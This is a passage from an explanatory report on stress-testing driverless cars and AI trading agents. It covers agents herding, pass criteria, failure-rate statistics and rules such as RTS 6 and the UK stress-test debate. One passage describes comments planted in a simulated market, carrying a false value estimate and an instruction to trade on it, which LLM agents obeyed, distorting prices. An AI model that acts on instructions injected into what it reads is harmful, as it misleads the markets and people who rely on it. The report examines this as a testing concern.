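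Wang and Saxena say that their agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock, and the square-root law for price impact suggests that it would have to be very thinly traded. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and a million shares traded a day, the law predicts that selling 120,000 shares lowers the price by about 0.35% (2% × 0.5 × √0.12), not 2.6%. If the agent count grows in proportion to depth, a crash in that stock would take more than 2,000 agents. For Microsoft, the same calculation gives about 13,000 agents, well beyond the range the team tested. These figures are rough because the law describes ordinary trading and may underestimate the effect of a rush to sell.

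The value traders are also unrealistically dependable. They always know the true value, never run out of money and do not react to the headline. In a real panic, some of them would wait for the company to respond, so the price could fall further and take longer to recover. However, the simulation also leaves out other investors who might buy at the low price, which could limit the fall.

The simulation also has only one stock, so it can't show losses spreading to other investments. In a real crash, investors who need cash may sell their other holdings, and funds that own the falling stock lose value too. The results are much stronger evidence of how these crashes develop and which controls interrupt them than of how many real accounts it would take to cause one.

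### Trading in step at live prices

Agents also make similar trades when they follow the real market. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 agents, each with a simulated account of $100,000, over seven trading days in October 2026. The agents used four language models and worked in groups of ten. Some groups could not communicate, while others shared message boards or notes.

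All 50 agents that used Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five agents that could not communicate with each other bought at the same price in the same second because they had the same instructions, prices and news.

Communication made selling more synchronized. The table shows the share of each group's sales made within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same stock.

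| Model | Isolated group | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53–91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40–75% |
| Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62–71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60–83% |

The study ran only one group of agents for each combination of model and communication method, so chance may explain some of the differences. Still, communicating groups were more synchronized than the isolated group in all 16 comparisons. Reading a new message from another agent had no detectable effect on trades that same morning, but trading rules spread among agents over one to four days.

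In one Opus group, all ten agents moved their stop-loss triggers for TSMC to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. Triggers this close together make a stop-loss chain reaction possible. Communication can spread precautions too, as agents in the same group also staggered some of their selling prices to avoid all selling at once.

False news also spread through shared notes. A DeepSeek agent mistook a report looking back at a March attack for news of a new one and used it to justify holding energy stocks. Another agent repeated the claim within two and a half minutes. A third agent checked the claim and published a correction, but three days later the first agent's notes still described the attack as new.

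These simulated orders did not move prices, so the experiment shows that agents trade together but not how that affects a market. It helps check the assumption that many agents will sell within minutes of one another. Testers need an isolated group for comparison, as Fayaz and colleagues had, because agents can trade alike without influencing each other.

### Mixed models can still act as one

A market with several models can lose its diversity when only one of them trades. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put five agents from each of three small models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, into one market and changed only the wording of company announcements. When a layoff announcement included an explanation, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and total orders went from a net 54 sales to a net 55 purchases.

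Rewording another announcement, about a company issuing new shares, changed which models traded but barely affected the balance of buy and sell orders. Markets with only one model were more one-sided. Under the original wording, all-Mistral markets only bought and all-Qwen markets only sold, while just four of 30 mixed markets were entirely one-sided. Mixing models therefore makes orders less one-sided, but the number of models in a market doesn't show how diverse its orders will be. Testers should run each news scenario in several wordings and record which models trade. The three models are old and small, so the exact proportions may not apply to current agents.

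### When agents steady the market

Agents that behave alike can make prices more accurate when the information they share is correct. Ross and colleagues simulated a market of language models and traders that bought and sold at random. The language models saw an estimate of the asset's true value, and the price stayed closer to that value when more of them took part. When every language model also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times its level with random traders alone.

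The comments included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the result combines believing false information with following an instruction. Comments containing only the false claim would be a fairer test of how agents respond to false news.

Some experiments have found that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic studies in which participants have private information about an investment and can see what others do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy others, accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. Models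 told to maximize profit began to copy others when this was profitable, but they passed up most of those opportunities.

This is consistent with the crash simulation. Participants in the herding experiment receive different information, so they stay independent if they trust it. After a headline, every agent has the same information, so those that trust it will all sell without copying anyone. The herding studies also leave out the condition that matters most for a stress test, because no experiment has yet tested whether agents copy each other more during a crisis.

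Studies of price bubbles disagree more directly. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that language models did not reliably produce the large bubbles that human traders create in the same experiment, although the models' strategies were more alike than the humans'. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where the price depends on six agents' forecasts of it. If all six forecast the true value of 60, the price is 60, but if all forecast 120, it rises to about 117. Some models kept the price near 60, while others drove it above 300.

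In *Machine Spirits*, identical setups with a mix of models sometimes stayed stable and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, so testers need to run each mixture many times. Advanced models that kept prices steady when trading only with each other began to follow trends when other agents did, which could raise their profits and make prices more volatile. A model's behavior in a market of its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behavior among other agents.

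Prompts can also change the size of bubbles. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran markets of 20 to 24 agents, which tended to expect recent price rises to continue. Bubbles were smaller when prompts discouraged such biases and larger when prompts encouraged them.

Researchers sometimes also use language models to stand in for the human traders in a simulated market. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), simulated traders reconsidered their strategy every ten trading days, and their switches only partly matched what theories of investor behavior predict. This mismatch matters for the simulated human traders because they determine who buys when the agents under test sell. The agents under test only have to behave like the deployed product, so they don't need to match those theories.

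## Deciding whether a system has passed

A system can pass a stress test by continuing to work within set limits, or by detecting that it can't and switching to a fallback in time. Testers need to define measurable criteria for both before the first run, because a team that sets the limits afterward can make almost any result look acceptable.

### Writing the criterion first

In internal documents, Tesla often tracks FSD's performance by counting "regressions". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked how Tesla defines the term and whether the definition has changed. If Tesla had narrowed the definition, the count could fall without FSD improving.

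NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash includes any crash in reduced visibility where FSD was engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. If NHTSA counted only crashes with FSD engaged at impact, it would miss those where the system switched itself off one second earlier.

The table gives invented criteria for two scenarios from the earlier rankings. The robotaxi's operating limits allow it to drive in fog only while visibility is above 100 meters.

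| | Robotaxi in thickening fog | Trading agent with a stale price feed |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Visibility falls from 200 to 50 meters in 20 seconds on a 65 mph freeway | The feed repeats its last prices for ten minutes while the market falls 4% |
| Keeps working | Drives normally while visibility is above 100 meters | Switches to a second, live feed and stays within its position limits |
| Falls back in time | Slows to 45 mph within 10 seconds of leaving its limits and stops on the shoulder within 60 | Cancels its open orders within 10 seconds of the freeze, sends no more and alerts a person |
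| Fails | Any collision, or a missed deadline even if the car hits nothing | Any order based on stale prices after the deadline, even a profitable one, or a drawdown above 20% by the next day's close |

Some lucky runs count as failures under the last row. A car that drives through fog without detecting it may reach the end of the route only because the road was empty. The trading agent that earned more after a false reading of zero holdings was also lucky.

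The fallback needs its own limits too. A robotaxi that stops in a freeway lane has fallen back, but another car may hit it.

### Was the warning early enough?

At 30 m/s (67 mph), a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over travels 90 meters before gaining control. An alert issued 60 meters before the hazard gives the driver only 2 seconds, so the system fails even if it identified the hazard correctly.

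An alert at 90 meters would also be too late if the car has to stop, because the driver would take control just as the car reached the hazard, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 meters. The software's delay, which NHTSA asked Tesla to report stage by stage, adds to the total. The first two times below are invented.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes the poor visibility | 1.0 s | 30 m |
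| Software alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver takes over | 3.0 s | 90 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 8.8 s | 199 m |

When fog limits visibility to 100 meters, the car has to either issue the alert because of the fog itself or slow down before any hazard, such as a stalled truck, comes into view.

Takeover times also vary between drivers. If 3 seconds is typical, about half of drivers need longer, so the criterion should use a slow driver's time, such as one that 95% of drivers can beat. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, gives drivers more time. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts its own emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 meters in 10 seconds.

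For a trading agent, testers can do the same calculation with losses instead of distance. Suppose the drawdown limit is 20%, the portfolio could lose 2 percentage points a minute, and the person in charge needs five minutes to respond. The alert has to come before the drawdown reaches 10%. If the person needs 12 minutes, no alert can be early enough, and the safeguard has to be automatic. Neither an alert nor an automatic halt helps when prices gap down overnight, so the test also needs a limit on the size of the agent's positions.

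### Missed detections and false alarms

A system that warns more readily misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. A false alarm can make a car brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind. Drivers who get many needless alerts may also start to ignore them.

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 500 hours of driving, and a detector catches 99% of those hours but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 hours, it catches about 20 dangerous hours and raises about 100 false alarms, so about five of every six alarms are false.

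The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *M* is the harm from missing it and *F* is the harm from a false alarm, the system should act when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. Emergency braking in dense traffic is more dangerous, so if a miss is only 20 times as harmful as braking hard for nothing, the threshold rises to about 5%. A car can therefore start to slow down on much weaker evidence than it needs for an emergency stop. These thresholds work only if the system is well calibrated.

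Needless trading halts also do harm, because a halted agent can't buy protection against a further fall or sell shares to raise cash. At the rate seen in the simulated market, the rule-based freeze would stop 400 DeepSeek agents about four times in an uneventful 6.5-hour trading day.

A complete pass criterion sets one limit for missed detections and another for false alarms. For a trading agent, testers can measure false alarms by counting needless halts on volatile but harmless days.

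### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works well above about 30 runs. The table uses the exact formula.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
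|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success, like most of those in the German street experiment, rules out almost nothing.

The same formula works for hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without one.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. One failure in 300 runs therefore gives a bound of 1.6%, and getting back to 1% would take about 474 runs in total, with no further failures.

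Testers also have to set the number of runs in advance. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a developer tests up to ten equally bad versions and submits the first one that passes, the chance of a pass rises to about 40%. For the same reason, testers should restart the count if the software changes during the test.

The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 runs. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

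Runs that share a street or a market period are not independent. Suppose a team makes ten runs on each of 30 streets, and results on the same street have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 runs then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

The problem is worse for trading agents. Running an agent 300 times through the April 2025 tariff shock shows how much its decisions vary in that one crash, but provides very little evidence about other crashes.

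### Failures the bound does not cover

The bound applies only to the kinds of scenario the testers sampled, in the proportions they sampled them. A car that completes 300 runs in fog without failing could still fail every time it faces low sun.

A low average failure rate can also hide one very dangerous condition, such as fog, and a moderate average drawdown can hide a few ruinous losses. An average drawdown of 8% across 100 market scenarios could come from 95 drawdowns of 5% and five of 65%.

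Testers can avoid this by requiring the system to pass in each condition separately, but that takes many more runs. Bounding the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs per condition, or 6,000 for 20 conditions. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, testers need about 600 clean runs per condition, or 12,000 in total, because each extra condition adds another chance that a bound is wrong.

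The calculation doesn't work for attacks or adaptive searches, since neither samples scenarios at random. A single serious failure found this way should fail the system if the attack or scenario is within the limits the testers set. If testers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched, so they should set the method and the number of attempts in advance.

### Standards and law for vehicles

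ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as camera software that loses track of a car in glare. Manufacturers following it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, decide how much risk is acceptable, and set a target for the amount of testing. The standard does not specify a maximum failure rate.

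ISO 21448 includes guidance on machine learning and covers weather and other conditions that degrade sensor data. It does not cover broken parts, which fall under ISO 26262, or cyberattacks. A company could therefore test for fog, a failed camera and spoofing under separate procedures without ever testing two of them together. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

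On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation that countries that do not, such as the United States, can use. A new UN regulation takes effect only after a six-month period for objections, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December.

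Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a summary from a site that follows vehicle rules. They also have to monitor their vehicles after launch and write a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale.

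The UN drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, the co-chair of the group that wrote them explained in a March session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on the rules covers behavior in normal, critical and failure situations, and how to show that a simulation is credible.

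This flexibility is useful because no single fog test would suit both a slow city shuttle and a freeway truck, but it also allows two manufacturers to choose different criteria and both say they passed. China's representative said in January that her country's regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. In the Tesla investigation, NHTSA describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and "to warn the driver appropriately". A warning-time criterion has the same two parts, but NHTSA's definition doesn't specify a number of seconds. In January, the US representative at the UN talks said the country intended to publish the draft Global Technical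 Regulation for public comment.

### Rules for automated trading

The EU regulation RTS 6, which has applied to algorithmic trading firms since 2018, sets more specific tests. At least once a year, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume in that period.

The two RTS 6 stress tests check whether a trading system can handle high volumes of messages and trades. An agent that sells everything because of a false headline could pass both, since it might send only one order. RTS 6 also requires more broadly that algorithms keep working effectively in stressed markets, or that the firm can switch them off, but it sets no numerical threshold for this.

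Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The agent keeps the shares it already owns when its orders are cancelled, so a firm can meet these requirements and still suffer a large drawdown.

RTS 6 does not mention machine learning. It comes closest to addressing corrupted inputs by requiring firms' continuity plans to cover the loss or alteration of critical data. Firms must also run simulated cyberattacks every year.

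In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when they send orders for customers. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Brokers must review these controls every year. Because the controls apply to orders regardless of what produced them, the rule does not require a stress test or mention learned models or corrupted inputs.

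The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, whose faulty software failed in 2012 to register that customer orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more. Knight lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. The trading agent that kept selling because its holdings never appeared to change made a similar mistake. Limits on total exposure could stop both errors even if nobody knew how the software reached its decisions, but they would not stop hundreds of customers' agents from each selling a small, permitted amount at the same time.

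### The UK debate over AI stress tests

The UK Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament that oversees financial policy, called for AI-specific stress tests in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 20, 2026). It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, to run the tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI. Neither was running such tests at the time, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

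The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied in a letter dated April 1. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests were valuable. She described three kinds of work:

- The Bank was analyzing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets.
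- It was working to add AI scenarios to tests of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions.
- With other countries' authorities, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and make a market shock worse.

The third is the closest to the committee's request, but it studies agents in general, so a particular firm could not use it to determine whether its own agent had passed. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the Bank's response but criticized the finance ministry, which had not yet brought any major AI or cloud company under the rules for critical suppliers.

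The herding work became *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In a simulated market, it compares portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. One aim is to find the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in late November.

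At the end of June, Breeden said the three institutions were also considering whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. If she is right, a pass criterion that depends on a person responding to an alert will suit fewer and fewer agents.

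On October 19, the FCA published its first examples of good and poor practice from firms' AI tests. In a speech that day, one of its executives said firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The FCA also confirmed its incident-reporting rules will extend to serious AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Near-miss reports could give testers scenarios that never became public, but different firms' stress tests will be comparable only if they use the same criteria.

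So far, few firms let AI agents trade freely. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents had deployed, or planned to deploy, agents that could take high-impact actions such as executing trades. These figures cover regulated firms, not the agents that private customers connect to their brokerage accounts.

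In its November assessment, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited. It warned that many agents responding to similar information could strain markets even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### What a test report should state

Since the rules leave most criteria to companies, an outsider needs enough detail to judge both the test and the result. A test report should state:

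1. **The system.** Give the exact software and model versions, the sensors or data feeds, and any prompts and risk limits. Say whether anything changed during the test.
2. **Its operating limits.** Say which scenarios fall inside them and which fall outside.
3. **Its training data.** List any corruptions, streets or market periods that appear in both training and testing. For a language model, give the date its training data ends.
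4. **The choice of scenarios.** Explain who chose them and how, and list those left out because they were too slow, costly or dangerous to run.
5. **The changes to the input.** Give severity in physical units or percentages, with the settings and random seeds needed to repeat the test.
6. **The attacker, if there is one.** State what the attacker knows and can change, and how many attempts the testers made.
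7. **The test environment.** Say whether the test was open-loop or closed-loop, and whether other drivers or traders responded to the system.
8. **The pass criteria.** Include the deadline for falling back and the date when the testers fixed the criteria.
9. **Every run.** Count runs and failures separately for each condition, and explain any that the testers discarded.
10. **The comparison runs.** Report results with clean inputs and, for trading, for an agent that never trades and one that buys and holds.
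11. **The worst result.** Describe it alongside the average, and give the upper bound on the failure rate for each condition.
12. **Fallbacks and false alarms.** Report how long each fallback took, what state it left the car or portfolio in, and how often the system fell back needlessly.
13. **The testers.** Say who ran the test, who paid for it and whether outsiders can examine the records.
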